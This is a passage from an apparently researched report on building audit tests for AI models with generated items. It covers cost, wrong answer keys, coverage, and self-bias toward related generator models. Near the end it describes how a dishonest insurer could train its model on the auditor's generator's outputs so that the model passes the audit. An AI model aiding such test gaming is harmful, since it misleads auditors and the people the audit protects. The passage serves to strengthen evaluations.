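1. Specialists take a good existing item and mark the parts that can change. The hernia question has seven, including the patient's age, the location of the pain and how suddenly it began.
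2. They list the values each slot can take and the combinations that make medical sense.
3. A program fills the slots with permitted combinations. The same rules determine the right answer for each one.

One template can produce hundreds or thousands of items. Gierl and Lai cite an estimate of $1,500 to $2,500 for each exam item that specialists write individually. They estimate that a 40-item adaptive exam given twice a year needs at least 2,000 items. At those rates, 2,000 items would cost $3 million to $5 million.

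Building a template takes the same work whether it produces ten items or ten thousand, so it is cheaper than writing items by hand only when many are needed. In school mathematics, the estimated break-even point is 173 to 247 items within one narrow content area, such as the areas of shapes in grades four to seven.

Audits need the opposite, a few items on each of many kinds of case. Suppose the insurer's 1,600-item audit used eight templates with 200 items each, roughly the break-even number per template. If ρ is 0.1, as in the earlier template example, the 1,600 items provide only as much information as 77 independent ones, and adding more items from the same eight templates could never raise that number above 80.

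The auditor can't spread the cost of a template over several audits either, because an insurer that has seen 200 filled-in copies can work out the template and train its next model on everything the template could produce. Belwalkar and Curnow, in *Future of Assessment*, list a similar weakness in exams for people, where similar items make coaching easier. Templates with more layers of variation produce items that look less alike, but the underlying rule stays the same. Templates are better suited to a narrow question, such as whether the insurer's model applies a deductible correctly, where the auditor wants many cases of one rule.

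### Asking a language model to write the items

A language model can work from a document instead of a template. Majurski and Matuszek (2025), in *Grounding Generative Evaluations of Language Models in Unsupervised Document Corpora*, use this procedure:

1. A program splits a document, such as a textbook, into sections.
2. A language model lists topics in each section that would make difficult questions for an expert.
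3. For each topic, the model writes a question, the correct answer and an explanation of why it is correct. For multiple-choice tests it also writes wrong options.
4. The models under test answer without seeing the document.

The generator works from a document that the tested models do not have, so it can write a correct answer key for a question it could not have answered from memory. An average run with GPT-4.1, the most expensive generator in the study, cost about $16, including testing.

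*YourBench* (2025) adds automatic checks. Several models write questions and quote the passage that supports each answer. A program then discards questions whose quotations do not closely match the source and keeps one question from each group of near-duplicates. Recreating seven MMLU subjects this way cost less than $15.

The low running costs leave out the work of writing good prompts. Gill, Ravichander and Marasović (2025), in *What Has Been Lost with Synthetic Evaluation?*, asked GPT-4-Turbo to recreate two human-written reading tests. CondaQA tests whether a reader understands what a negation implies, and DROP tests calculation with quantities in a passage. The instructions written for human workers gave poor results when used as prompts. Early versions of new prompts produced valid questions (ones that followed the original guidelines) only 37.5% of the time for CondaQA and 25% for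 DROP.

Gill and colleagues then had the model write eight questions per passage and used further model calls to filter them. This raised the valid share to 72.8% for CondaQA and 88.7% for DROP. The final DROP prompt scored 100% on a trial batch of 16 questions but 88.7% on a larger sample, so a few good early items aren't enough reason for an auditor to trust a generator.

GPT-4-Turbo is now an old model, and items written by newer models probably need less filtering. *Benchmarking the Benchmarks* (2026) compares tests that five models wrote for conversational agents and reports that more capable models tend to write better and more complex tests.

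### Starting from newly published work

The auditor can also start from something people have just made for another purpose. A programming contest supplies problems and tests for the solutions, and a new research paper supplies facts to ask about. A software repair supplies a bug for the model to fix and a way to test the fix. Unlike the other two methods, this one depends on a steady supply of new human work, so an auditor who wants 1,600 new contest problems has to wait for people to hold enough contests.

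Liu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *MMBench-Live*, apply this method to MMBench, a public multiple-choice test for models that interpret images.

1. A model writes a structured description of each task in MMBench.
2. A program searches for suitable images, mostly recent uploads. Another model inspects the first ten results of a search and rewrites the query if fewer than seven fit the task.
3. GPT-5 Mini and Gemini 3 Flash write candidate questions, each with an answer and a step-by-step plan for working it out.
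4. Software tools carry out the plan by detecting objects, estimating distances or reading text in the image. A language model that cannot see the image works out an answer from the tools' output. The item survives only if this answer matches the original one.

The pipeline produced 5,900 items in one to two hours for about $30. Liu and colleagues estimate that building a set of this size manually takes one to two months and costs thousands to tens of thousands of dollars.

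The speed may be more valuable to an auditor than the low cost. A pipeline that takes two hours can start after the owner has committed to its model, so there is no secret stock of items to leak. The auditor can then even test the items on one of the audited company's own hosted models. Expert checking would take longer, but it could also happen after the commitment.

The source material must also be newer than the commitment. Liu and colleagues' keyword search accepts images uploaded within the past year, and a model finished last month could have trained on many of those. They looked for signs of memorisation by measuring how much the confidence of one model, Qwen2.5-VL, fell when they reworded a question. It fell by 1.2 percentage points on MMBench and 0.6 on the new items. Qwen2.5-VL is older than the generators that wrote the new questions, so it cannot have memorised them. The 0.6-point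 fall must therefore have another cause, which makes the method a weak test for leaks.

In the insurer's case, the best new items would come from claims that customers file after the insurer has committed, because the audit is about that kind of case. The auditor would need customers' permission to use their medical details, and would have to get the claims from customers or hospitals, because the insurer could otherwise choose which ones to hand over. Nobody would have to write these items, but specialists would still have to decide the right answer for each claim.

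### The price after checking

Liu and colleagues paid $30 for 5,900 items, or about half a cent each. To estimate how many answer keys were correct, they checked a random 10% of the images for each task by hand, then repeated this with two more samples. An average of 96.06% were correct. That implies about 230 wrong keys in the whole set, which an auditor can find only by checking every item.

Gill and colleagues' study suggests that checking costs about $4.21 per question, with three answers to each, when the checkers need no special knowledge. They paid people they recruited online $1,744 for 1,242 answers. At that rate, checking 5,900 items would cost about $25,000, more than 800 times as much as generating them. If the checkers removed exactly the 4% of items with wrong keys, each usable item would cost $4.39.

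Insurance claims items need specialists. The next table starts from the earlier estimate of $206 per usable claims item and removes only the $80 for writing each draft.

| Who writes the claim | Cost per draft | Share that survives | Cost per usable item | 1,600 items |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A specialist | $165 | 80% | $206 | $330,000 |
| A language model | $85 | 80% | $106 | $170,000 |
| A language model | $85 | 73%, as for CondaQA | $117 | $187,000 |
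| A language model | $85 | 50% | $170 | $272,000 |

Generated claims are cheaper as long as more than about 41% of them survive checking. The saving is real, but far smaller than the thousandfold reduction you would expect from the price of generation alone. For difficult tasks, checking a problem can cost more than writing it, and checking costs the same whether an expert or a model wrote the problem.

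Language models could do the checking for much less, but they are not reliable enough to be the final check. In *Benchmarking the Benchmarks*, a human annotator and three model judges rated 50 generated tasks on three measures of quality. The correlations between the human's ratings and the models' ranged from 0.32 to 0.67, which is moderate to fairly strong agreement.

*Towards Understanding Bias in Synthetic Data for Evaluation* (2025) compares human and model scores for how relevant a document is to a search. The models' scores were about 0.28 higher than the human scores on average, and individual scores could differ by about two grades. Model judges are good enough to discard obviously bad draft items before the auditor pays specialists to read the rest.

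### What 4% wrong keys do to a 95% threshold

Even if 96% of the keys are correct, they still need checking, because the wrong ones can make an honest model fail the audit. Suppose the insurer's claims had the same share of wrong keys as Liu and colleagues' items, 3.94%. By the formula for wrong keys, an honest model with a 5% error rate would then have a measured error rate of about 8.5%. In the 1,600-item audit it would make about 137 apparent errors, above the limit of 108, and would pass less than 1% of the time.

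Even a perfect model would score only about 96%. If the threshold is 95% correct, with no allowance for chance, a model would need a true accuracy of about 98.8% to reach it on average. A rule meant to allow 5% errors would in practice allow about 1.2%.

Raising the error limit to compensate would not be safe either. Liu and colleagues' three samples total roughly 1,770 checks, so the uncertainty is at least ±0.9 points, nearly half of the insurer's 2-point margin. A higher limit also would not address mistakes that the generator shares with the audited model.

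### Do the items cover the right cases?

Even when the answer keys are correct, the guarantee from a random sample applies only to the population the auditor sampled. If a language model invents the claims, a pass shows only that the insurer's model does well on claims like those the generator writes. Suppose 3% of real claims involve an unusual combination of treatments that the generator never produces. The insurer's model could wrongly deny all of them, adding about 3 percentage points to its true error rate, and no number of generated items would reveal these errors.

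The generators that write the most valid questions may also write the least varied ones. For *YourBench*, 20 trained annotators judged 2,000 questions from many generators, with three ratings per question, and found about 85% valid, meaning clear, sensible and answerable from the source document. OpenAI's o3-mini had the highest validity, at 96%, but it often wrote routine questions and scored low on diversity. Qwen2.5 32B scored highest on diversity, with somewhat lower validity. DeepSeek V3 did well on both, so a generator can be both reliable and varied, but an auditor who picks one only for its validity could end up with a repetitive test.

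Liu and colleagues tried to preserve MMBench's coverage by describing its recurring visual patterns and searching for images that match. They compared the results in detail for one task, on spatial relations. The original has 18 types of relation and the new version has 36, but four of the five most common types are the same. They see this as wider coverage that keeps the core of the original, which is reasonable for a benchmark that tracks progress. For a pass/fail audit, though, the new version is a different test, and the old threshold may no longer fit.

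### Why difficulty has a ceiling

Gill and colleagues asked 16 language researchers to compare human-written and generated material without telling them which was which. The researchers generally preferred the generated versions, which followed the guidelines more closely. Yet the generated versions were mostly easier for AI models. Gill and colleagues suspect that human writers add variety that the guidelines don't require, and that this variety helps make questions hard.

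Expert approval is therefore a poor measure of difficulty, and so is the approval of other models. In *CHIMERA* (2026), two model judges compared mathematics and physics problems from Humanity's Last Exam with problems generated by GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, and on average rated the generated problems higher for clarity, soundness and depth of reasoning. These ratings do not show that the generated problems are as hard to solve or that their answer keys are correct. The judges also came from the same companies as the generators, OpenAI and Google, and may have favoured the generators' style.

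More fundamentally, a generator cannot reliably write the answer key for an item it cannot solve. If a model gets 70% of a certain kind of problem right, roughly 30% of the keys it works out for those problems will be wrong. Having the model solve each problem several times and keeping only the problems it answers consistently removes many of these errors, but not the ones it makes every time. Gill and colleagues found that models could not yet reliably answer even the questions they had generated, so making the items harder would have required much more human work.

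One of the two main ways around this limit is to start from the answer. For the insurer, a program could choose "deny, because the treatment took place after the policy lapsed" and have a model write a claim file with dates to match. The answer key is then right unless the text accidentally introduces another issue. Majurski and Matuszek's method is similar, because the answer is already in the document. But starting from the answer works best when a clear rule settles the claim, and the hardest claims are often the ones where specialists have to weigh the evidence.

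The other way is to run code, as *InfoSynth* (2026) does to check the programming problems it generates. A program that runs and passes its tests is much stronger evidence than a model's opinion. But if the same model writes the question, the solution and the tests, it can make the same mistake in all three. Tests from real software projects have faults too. SWE-bench asks models to fix real bugs, and to make its 500-task Verified version, people screened out tasks that were unclear or wrongly tested (Zhu, Zhang and colleagues, *EvalBuilder*, 2026).

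Automatic checks can also make a test easier by removing items that the checker cannot solve. Suppose the insurer's model wrongly decides 4% of routine claims and 29% of hard ones, and a fifth of all claims are hard. Its true error rate is 9%, so it should fail the audit. If the checks remove half of the hard claims, the model's measured error rate falls to about 6.8%. It will then pass the 1,600-item audit about half the time, even if every remaining answer key is correct.

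### The same ranking with different scores

Researchers test whether generated and human-written items measure the same thing by giving both to the same models. Most report the Spearman correlation between the two resulting rankings of the models, which is 1 if the rankings are identical, around 0 if they are unrelated and −1 if they are reversed. The two Spearman values for Gill and colleagues in this table are calculated from their published scores.

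| Comparison | Spearman correlation | Scores on generated items |
|---|---|---|
| Gill and colleagues, DROP, 5 models | 1.0 | 17 to 24 points higher |
| Gill and colleagues, CondaQA, 5 models | −0.3 | 0 to 14 points higher |
| *YourBench*, seven MMLU subjects, 8 models | 1.0 | Lower |
| Majurski and Matuszek, 12 datasets | 0.91 | Slightly higher |
| Liu and colleagues, MMBench, 6 models | 0.83 | Linear correlation of 0.89 |
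| Zhu and colleagues, agent tasks, 10 models | −0.19 to 0.59 | Off by 3 to 34 points on average |

On DROP, the five models ranked in the same order on both sets of questions, but they averaged 61 on the human-written questions and 82 on the generated ones, with partial credit allowed. If the pass mark were 70, only o3-mini would pass the human-written test, while all five models would pass the generated one.

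The Pearson correlation, which measures how closely two sets of scores follow a straight line, does not reveal this problem either, because adding 20 points to every model's score would not change it. It is 0.94 for the DROP scores. Majurski and Matuszek report a correlation of 0.74 across their datasets. At that correlation, if models' scores on the human-written test had a standard deviation of 10 points, predictions from the generated test would typically miss by about 6.7 points, even after the best straight-line correction.

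In 11 of the 12 datasets, a language model had reworded the human-written questions so they made sense without the source text, and had written wrong options for the multiple-choice version. This may have made the two tests more alike.

An auditor cannot correct for the difficulty of generated items by subtracting a fixed amount, because the difference varies between studies and between models. Generated items were easier in Gill and colleagues' study but harder in *YourBench*. On CondaQA, Llama 3.3 scored less than half a point higher on the generated questions, while GPT-4o scored 14 points higher and moved from last place to first. The test sets were small, so chance may explain part of the change in ranking.

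Scores can also change when the auditor replaces part of the pipeline. Liu and colleagues rebuilt their test using Qwen models instead of GPT-5 Mini to describe tasks and collect images. Five of the six tested models scored 2.2 to 3.1 points lower on the rebuilt test, and one scored 2.0 points higher. If the rebuilt test had as many items as the original, chance alone would rarely move a score by more than about 1.5 points. The insurer's audit has a margin of 2 points, so whether a borderline model passes could depend on which pipeline the auditor uses.

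Zhu and colleagues got the weakest results, although they set the generators a harder task. They gave AI agents up to 16 hours to build cheap substitutes for SWE-bench Verified and Terminal-Bench. The agents could see the real scores of seven models and revise their tests to match them. The researchers then tested those seven models again, along with three that the agents had not seen.

The ten resulting tests show that a test can rank models relatively well but get their scores wrong, or the reverse. Claude Opus 4.7's version of SWE-bench Verified ranked models best, with a correlation of 0.59, but its scores were 22 points too high on average. DeepSeek-V4-Flash's version had scores that were off by only 3 points on average, but it put fewer than half of the pairs of models in the right order. This combination can occur when the models' real scores are close together and the test gives every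 model roughly the same score.

DeepSeek-V4-Pro's version of SWE-bench Verified was also much less accurate on new models. It correctly ordered 70% of pairs among the seven models used to build it, but only 14% of pairs that included a new model. An audit always involves a new model, so agreement on the models used to build a test is weak evidence that it will rank a new one correctly.

### Generated exams for people

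Examiners have also used language models to write exams for people. *AI-Assisted Exam Variant Generation* (Burke, 2025) describes how an instructor at Franklin University Switzerland used ChatGPT to write parallel versions of exams in two courses, Quantitative Reasoning and Data Mining. The instructor first separated features that affect difficulty, such as numerical values and problem type, from superficial details such as names. ChatGPT then wrote new versions within those limits, and the instructor checked and corrected them.

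Some corrections were essential. ChatGPT gave broad time periods where students needed exact dates, and it set numerical limits that left no data to analyse. Burke reports that the final versions were statistically equivalent and took less time to prepare. This case study covers two courses at one university, so it is weak evidence for equivalence, but it shows the kind of mistake a reviewer has to catch.

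Burke also cites a medical study in which clinical questions written by language models performed comparably to traditional ones after expert review. In a chemistry study he cites, generated questions still needed expert checking. These results support using generated items after a person has corrected them, but not straight from the model.

Results from students are also a poor guide to how hard an item is for an AI model. A long calculation can be hard for a student but trivial for a model that can run code. Gierl and Lai note that generated items still need a trial to establish their difficulty, which is impractical with people for thousands of items. They point instead to statistical methods that predict difficulty. For an AI audit, running the items on several public models is easier.

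### Expert-written items have errors too

Defenders of generated items can reply that expert-written items do not meet the same standard. Epoch AI had to correct or remove 42% of FrontierMath's problems, while only about 4% of Liu and colleagues' answer keys were wrong. But comparing these two rates is unfair to the experts, because it is much harder to write a correct answer key for a research-level mathematics problem than for a question about a photograph.

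Gill and colleagues offer a fairer comparison, since both versions of their tests cover the same subject. Their researchers judged 65% of the generated CondaQA questions and 58% of the originals valid. For DROP, the figures were 81% and 78%. The differences are small, the study was small, and the original writers were mostly crowdworkers rather than specialists. Still, the results are no reason to prefer an item just because a person wrote it, so an auditor should check both kinds equally carefully.

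Errors in human-written tests also make score gaps between the original and generated versions harder to interpret. Gill and colleagues kept a generated question only if at least two of three people gave the same answer, but they did not filter the originals this way. Some of the 21-point gap on DROP may therefore come from ambiguous originals rather than easier generated questions. Either way, the auditor could not use the same threshold for both versions.

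## Do generated items favour models related to their generator?

A language model usually does better on items it wrote than its results elsewhere would predict. In the most detailed study of this generator self-bias, two thirds or more of the advantage came from wrong answer keys, because models gave the same wrong answers when they took the test. Specialists can remove most of that part by checking the keys, but a smaller advantage from the choice of subjects and the wording remains. Models related to the generator may share it, although much of the evidence about related models concerns models that grade answers rather than write items.

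### Seven models on their own tests

In *SILENCER*, Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025) had seven language models write tests of mathematics and language understanding, then gave every test to all seven. The models included GPT-4o, its smaller version GPT-4o mini, Claude 3.5 Haiku and Gemini 2.0 Flash. For comparison, all seven also took two human-written benchmarks on the same subjects, MATH and MMLU-Pro.

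Raw scores cannot reveal self-bias, because one test may simply be easier than another. Yuan and colleagues therefore compare each model with a group of reference models that took the same test:

relative performance = model's accuracy ÷ average accuracy of the reference models

self-bias = relative performance on the model's own test − relative performance on the human-written test

Suppose a model scores 80% on the human-written test and the reference models also average 80%, so its relative performance is 1. If it scores 77% on the test it generated, where the reference models average 70%, its relative performance is 1.1. Its self-bias is then 0.1, even though its raw score fell.

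Average self-bias was 0.103 in mathematics and 0.058 in language understanding. These are differences between ratios. If the reference models averaged 70% accuracy, these differences would correspond to about 7 and 4 percentage points of accuracy.

Compared with the other models, some did worse on most of the generated tests than on the human-written ones, probably because they had trained on the benchmark's questions (contamination). A statistical check flagged two of the seven models for contamination on MATH and four on MMLU-Pro. Their scores on the human-written tests are probably too high, which makes their self-bias look too small and the other models' self-bias look too large.

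Some models' earlier exposure to a test should not change the two averages. The seven models were also the reference group in this comparison, so their relative performance on any test averages exactly 1.

### Where the advantage comes from

Yuan and colleagues then let each model supply only one part of a test at a time.

| Source of the advantage | What the model supplied | Mathematics | Language understanding |
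|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong keys | Answer keys for human-written questions | 0.092 (67%) | 0.055 (80%) |
| Choice of subject | Questions, which another model reworded and answered | 0.025 (18%) | 0.008 (11%) |
| Style | New wording for human-written questions | 0.021 (15%) | 0.006 (9%) |

The percentages are shares of the sum of the three parts. That sum exceeds the self-bias Yuan and colleagues measured on complete tests by about a third in mathematics and a fifth in language understanding, so the parts overlap and the split is approximate.

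The figures for subject choice are the least certain. Ideally, human annotators would have reworded each model's questions and written new answer keys, but this was impractical at such a scale, so OpenAI's o3-mini did it instead. If o3-mini shares mistakes with GPT-4o, for example, its keys would favour GPT-4o too.

Wrong answer keys mattered so much because they were common. o3-mini marked about 12% of the generated mathematics keys as wrong, ranging from 7% for the best generator to 18% for the worst. Newer models would probably make fewer mistakes, except on harder items.

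An earlier formula for wrong keys assumed that the model's errors and the key's errors are unrelated. Without that assumption, for items with two possible answers, it becomes

measured error rate = e + k − 2b

where e is the model's true error rate, k is the share of wrong keys and b is the share of items on which both are wrong. Suppose the insurer's model has a true error rate of 9%, so it should fail, and 9% of the keys are wrong. If the errors are unrelated, its measured error rate is about 16%. But if the model repeats two thirds of the generator's mistakes, b is 6% and the measured error rate is also 6%. The model would then pass the 1,600-item audit about 90% of the time.

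Yuan and colleagues also prove that, on average across a group of models, a model agrees with its own keys at least as often as with keys from a randomly chosen member of the group. Suppose one model approves a certain claim 90% of the time and another approves it 30% of the time. Two separate answers from the first model match 82% of the time, and two from the second match 58% of the time, an average of 70%. An answer from the first matches one from the second only 34% of the time. Because the proof is about the average, a particular model can still score higher on another model's keys than on its own.

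### When the generator also grades

*When LLMs Benchmark Themselves* (Xu, Agrawal and colleagues, 2025) examines what happens when one model both writes a test and grades the answers. The test is translation, which has no single right answer and so needs a grader. Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4.1 and Claude Opus 4 each wrote 200 texts per language direction, and all three translated every text. The main results are for translation into English from Bemba, Luo, Aymara and Kurdish.

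For each text, the three translations receive ranks, with 1 the best. Self-bias is the difference between two averages:

self-bias = model's average rank on its own test − its average rank on the other two models' tests

Claude's average rank was 1.123 on the tests it wrote and graded itself, 1.564 on Gemini's and 1.782 on GPT-4.1's. Its self-bias is the first number minus the average of the other two (1.673), which gives −0.550. A negative value means that a model ranks better on its own tests. Each of the three models came first on its own tests, so a company choosing a translator would get a different winner depending on whose tests it used.

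To separate the effect of the texts from that of the grading, Xu and colleagues replaced the model's grades with scores from MetricX-QE, an automatic measure of translation quality.

| What the model supplied | Gemini | GPT-4.1 | Claude |
|---|---|---|---|
| Texts only | −0.124 | −0.239 | −0.093 |
| Texts and grading | −0.261 | −0.294 | −0.550 |

With the texts alone, the bias is about half its full size for Gemini, four fifths for GPT-4.1 and a sixth for Claude. Google makes both MetricX-QE and Gemini and employs most of the researchers, but Gemini did not show the largest bias under that metric.

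The baseline in these figures is not neutral. If Gemini's test favours Gemini, it pushes Claude's rank down, which makes Claude's own test appear to favour Claude more. The figures therefore measure how much each model's test favours it relative to the other tests, not how far the model's rank is from its true rank, and they can't be converted into an error rate.

One cause is that a model tends to produce texts it can translate well when it writes the reference translation too. On Bemba, Gemini's error score under MetricX-QE was 8.49 when it wrote only the text and 2.73 when it wrote both. Claude's score hardly changed, from 4.07 to 3.89. A generator that writes an insurance claim and its decision together could likewise produce too few claims that it finds difficult.

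The other cause is repetition. Each model's texts resembled one another, even on different topics, more than they resembled the other models' texts. In Aymara and Bemba, 22% of Gemini's texts repeated phrases many times. Gemini handled this slightly better than its competitors, leaving the repetition in 77 of its 89 translations of these texts, compared with 81 for GPT-4.1 and 84 for Claude. That difference is too small to explain much of the bias.

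Self-bias was much weaker when the models wrote in English, with text-only figures between −0.08 and 0.05 for English texts to be translated into Aymara or Bemba. Xu and colleagues found a similar pattern with open-ended chat questions, where Gemini and Claude showed little self-bias in English and Korean but a clear one in Bemba. But GPT-4.1's self-bias was about −0.2 in all three languages, so writing in a widely used language does not always prevent it.

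Kurdish was an exception for Gemini, which showed no self-bias there (0.005). Xu and colleagues suggest that models have seen more Kurdish than Bemba, Aymara or Luo, and so write more varied texts in it. This cannot be the whole explanation, since GPT-4.1 and Claude still favoured themselves on Kurdish (−0.150 and −0.425). English insurance claims are probably closer to the cases with mild self-bias, though claim files are formulaic enough that a generator might repeat itself anyway.

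### What remains when the keys are fixed

In the insurer's audit, a program compares each "approve" or "deny" with the key, so grading adds no bias. But keys fixed in advance can still be wrong. If the generator wrote them and nobody checked them, the audit still has the largest source of bias found in Yuan and colleagues' study.

If specialists correct the answer keys, the only remaining sources of bias are subject choice and style. In Yuan and colleagues' figures, these add up to about 0.045 in mathematics and 0.014 in language understanding. If the same bias applied to insurance claims and the reference models averaged 91% correct, a related model would gain about 4.1 percentage points using the mathematics figure, or 1.3 using the language understanding figure.

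Even the smaller gain matters when the margin is 2 points. A model with a true error rate of 9% would have a measured rate of about 7.7% and pass the 1,600-item audit about 7% of the time, instead of less than 0.1%. With the larger gain, it would almost always pass. These figures are rough because the two parts overlap and neither study tested decisions on claims. But they show that correct answer keys alone do not make it safe for a model to write its own audit.

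Building items from real claims reduces the bias further, because the subjects no longer come from the generator. If the generator only converts a customer's file into a standard format, the main advantage left to related models is the generator's style.

### Relatives of the generator

An auditor is unlikely to let the audited model write its own test. A more likely problem is that the insurer built its model on a public one, or trained it on another model's answers, and the auditor's generator comes from the same family. Neither study settles whether generated items would favour the insurer's model in that case. Yuan and colleagues included two related models, GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini, but did not analyse related pairs separately. Xu and colleagues' three main models come from different companies.

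The closest evidence comes from tests of search engines, where the items are search queries and the systems under test may use the same language model that wrote them. *Towards Understanding Bias in Synthetic Data for Evaluation* reports that GPT-based systems did consistently better on queries written by GPT-4. But it used only 18 queries from GPT-4 and 13 from T5, an older model, and the finding comes from comparing plots of the scores. The paper's statistical analysis tests for bias towards GPT-based systems in GPT-4's grading, not in its queries. *Synthetic Test Collections for Retrieval Evaluation* (2024), which also used queries from GPT-4 and T5, found no clear sign that queries favoured systems related to the model that wrote them. On this evidence, the advantage of being tested on a related model's queries could be small or absent.

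**Answer keys.** There is better evidence that related models make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measured how often two models chose the same wrong answer on multiple-choice questions that both got wrong.

| | Hugging Face leaderboard | HELM |
|---|---|---|
| Models | 349 | 71 |
| Same wrong answer, average pair | 42% | 60% |
| Same wrong answer, by chance | 13% | 33% |
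| Increase if both come from the same company | 6.6 points | 2.2 points |
| Increase if both share a base architecture | 7.6 points | Not measured |
| Increase if both are much more accurate than average | 5.0 points | 13.5 points |

"Much more accurate" here means one standard deviation above the average model. On HELM, two strong models from different companies are therefore more likely to share a wrong answer than two average models from the same company. Some of this agreement may be harmless, because if the benchmark's answer key is wrong, two models that both give the right answer will seem to share a mistake.

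Kim and colleagues then replaced the human answer keys with one model's answers. This lowered the scores of models more accurate than that one and raised the scores of less accurate models, in some cases especially those from the same company. This is the closest thing to a direct test of how wrong keys affect related models, and the result is a problem for the insurer's audit because an auditor would normally choose a generator more capable than the audited model, and unchecked keys would then inflate the audited model's score.

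Much of the correlation between models' errors in *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) may come from the way the paper measures errors, so the evidence may be weaker than it seems. On 568 forecasting questions, the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini had correlations of 0.74 to 0.82. The paper defines error as the forecast probability minus the outcome, which is 0 or 1 and the same for all three models. Two forecasters who answered 50% to every question would therefore have perfectly correlated errors without sharing any particular misconception.

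Most research on model families concerns grading. Li, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Preference Leakage*, trained copies of a small model on 30,000 answers written by GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Flash or Llama 3.3. They had the three larger models compare answers from these "students". The leakage score measures how much more often a grader prefers its own student than two graders do on average. If Gemini's student wins 60% of comparisons when Gemini grades and 40% when GPT-4o grades, the average is 50%, and Gemini's 60% is a fifth, or 20%, higher.

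| Relation between the grader and the model that wrote the training answers | Leakage score |
|---|---|
| Same model | 23.6% |
| The writer itself trained on the grader's answers | 19.3% to 22.3% |
| Same family and series | 8.9% |
| Same family, older series | 2.8% |

These scores are for GPT-4o and Gemini with Mistral-7B as the student. The score between GPT-4o and Llama 3.3 was close to zero, so the effect is not universal. Other studies of graders also have mixed results. *Play Favorites* (2025) found that GPT and Claude models gave higher scores to other models in their own family, while Llama and Mistral models did not. *SynDL* (2024) found that GPT-based search systems did not rank higher when GPT-4 graded the documents.

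Fixed answer keys remove this kind of bias, and mathematical questions with definite answers showed the least of it even when a model graded them. But the students picked up recognisable traits from their teachers. A simple classifier was 82% accurate at identifying which of the three models had trained a student, compared with 33% by chance. The experiment did not test whether those traits also help a student on items that its teacher wrote.

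Decision trees that work from a table of facts gain no advantage from familiar wording. But if the insurer trained its trees on past claims labelled by GPT-4o, they have learned some of GPT-4o's mistakes, and answer keys written by GPT-4o would hide those mistakes.

### Items chosen to defeat a model

Filtering can produce the opposite bias. Humanity's Last Exam and Tier 4 of FrontierMath both favoured questions that particular AI models could not solve. A model used as a filter starts with a score near zero on the surviving items. A competitor of equal ability will do better, unless it makes the same mistakes.

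Filtering test items with a model also puts related models at a disadvantage. Suppose an auditor wants harder claims, so it runs a public model on a large random batch and discards half of the claims the model gets right. The public model gets 10% of the batch wrong. Two insurers' models both have a true error rate of 5%. The one unrelated to the public model still has a measured error rate of 5% on the filtered claims. The other comes from the same family as the public model and errs on 30% of the claims that model got wrong. Its measured error rate rises to about 7.3%, and it passes the 1,600-item audit less than a quarter of the time, although it should pass.

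Automatic checks that remove items the checking model cannot solve have the opposite effect, and they help models related to the checker most. Suppose the checker gets 10% of claims wrong and a program drops all of these. If an insurer's model has a true error rate of 9% and also gets half of the dropped claims wrong, its measured error rate falls to about 4.4%, and it almost always passes. An auditor should therefore send disputed items to a specialist instead of dropping them.

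### What the remedies achieve

Yuan and colleagues' own remedy, SILENCER, combines several steps:

1. The generators pool their lists of topics, so that no model relies only on its own.
2. They reword one another's questions at random, which is called cross-paraphrasing.
3. Each generator reviews its answer keys after seeing how the other models answered.
4. A program mixes the resulting tests, giving more weight to generators whose results agree with those of the whole mixture.

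This table shows the average self-bias after each change. The starting values differ slightly from the earlier ones because the reference group is larger.

| Remedy | Mathematics | Language understanding | Commonsense reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.121 | 0.080 | 0.110 |
| Pooled topics only | 0.118 | 0.075 | 0.106 |
| Cross-paraphrasing only | 0.107 | 0.076 | 0.111 |
| Key review by models only | 0.111 | 0.058 | 0.102 |
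| All three | 0.100 | 0.052 | 0.093 |
| All three, with equal mixing | 0.022 | 0.008 | 0.018 |
| All three, with weighted mixing | 0.014 | 0.001 | 0.005 |

Mixing items from different generators accounts for most of the reduction in self-bias, largely because a model that wrote one seventh of the items has its full advantage only on that seventh. With equal mixing, self-bias fell from 0.031 with three generators to 0.008 with seven. A larger test did not help, as self-bias under equal mixing stayed at about 0.021 when the number of questions per subtask rose from 50 to 200.

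Reviewing the answer keys reduced the self-bias surprisingly little, given that wrong keys were its main source. In mathematics, the review removed only about 8% of the bias. The review was weak, because it lowered the share of wrong keys only from 12.3% to 10.8%, and Gemini's keys became slightly worse. Specialists should do much better, but Yuan and colleagues did not measure this.

Weighted mixing treats agreement with the other generators as a sign of quality, which is a more serious weakness in an audit than in a research benchmark. If most generators make the same mistake, one that avoids it will agree less with the mixture and may receive less weight. Kim and colleagues' results suggest that strong models share enough errors to make this plausible.

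Across three subjects and two ways of generating questions, SILENCER raised the average correlation between generated and human-written benchmarks from 0.655 to 0.833 and used about 30% more computation. This is a clear improvement, but the generated tests are still a poor basis for pass/fail decisions. If scores on the human-written test had a standard deviation of 10 points, predictions from the generated test would typically be off by about 5.5 points, compared with 7.6 before.

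Choosing more varied texts helps less. Xu and colleagues compared the 50 most varied of each model's 200 texts with 50 random ones, using MetricX-QE as the grader. Self-bias went from −0.207 on the random texts to −0.170 on the varied ones for Gemini, from −0.240 to −0.195 for GPT-4.1 and from −0.053 to 0.045 for Claude. When the generator also did the grading, GPT-4.1's bias did not improve. Selecting for variety also favours unusual cases, so the selected claims would no longer be a random sample of what the insurer receives.

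The simplest remedy is to exclude the owner's own models as generators. This removes self-bias in the strict sense at almost no cost, but the auditor also has to identify related models. The auditor can ask which model the insurer started from and which models' answers it used for training. The proof usually reveals the architecture, which lets the auditor partly check the first answer but not the second. Public information is not enough either. Kim and colleagues found two models from different companies, Google and Writer, that gave the same answer on 99.9% of the questions both got wrong, with no publicly stated connection between them.

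Exclusion may matter less when the generator is far stronger than the models it tests. In Xu and colleagues' study, three models each wrote and graded their own test, and all three ranked Gemma 3, Mistral Large and Qwen3 in the same order. But the ranked models were clearly different from one another, and the insurer has to meet a fixed threshold rather than rank models.

A dishonest insurer can also deliberately make its model resemble the generator. If it knows which generator the auditor will use, it can have that generator write a million claims with answer keys and train its own model on them. The insurer's model would learn the generator's style, usual subjects and mistakes without seeing an audit item. The auditor should therefore choose several generators at random from a long list, and only after the insurer has committed to its model. If four generators supply equal shares of the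 items and one is closely related to the insurer's model, a 4-point advantage on that generator's items adds 1 point to the overall score, half of the 2-point margin.

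## Can a few expert-written items correct many generated ones?

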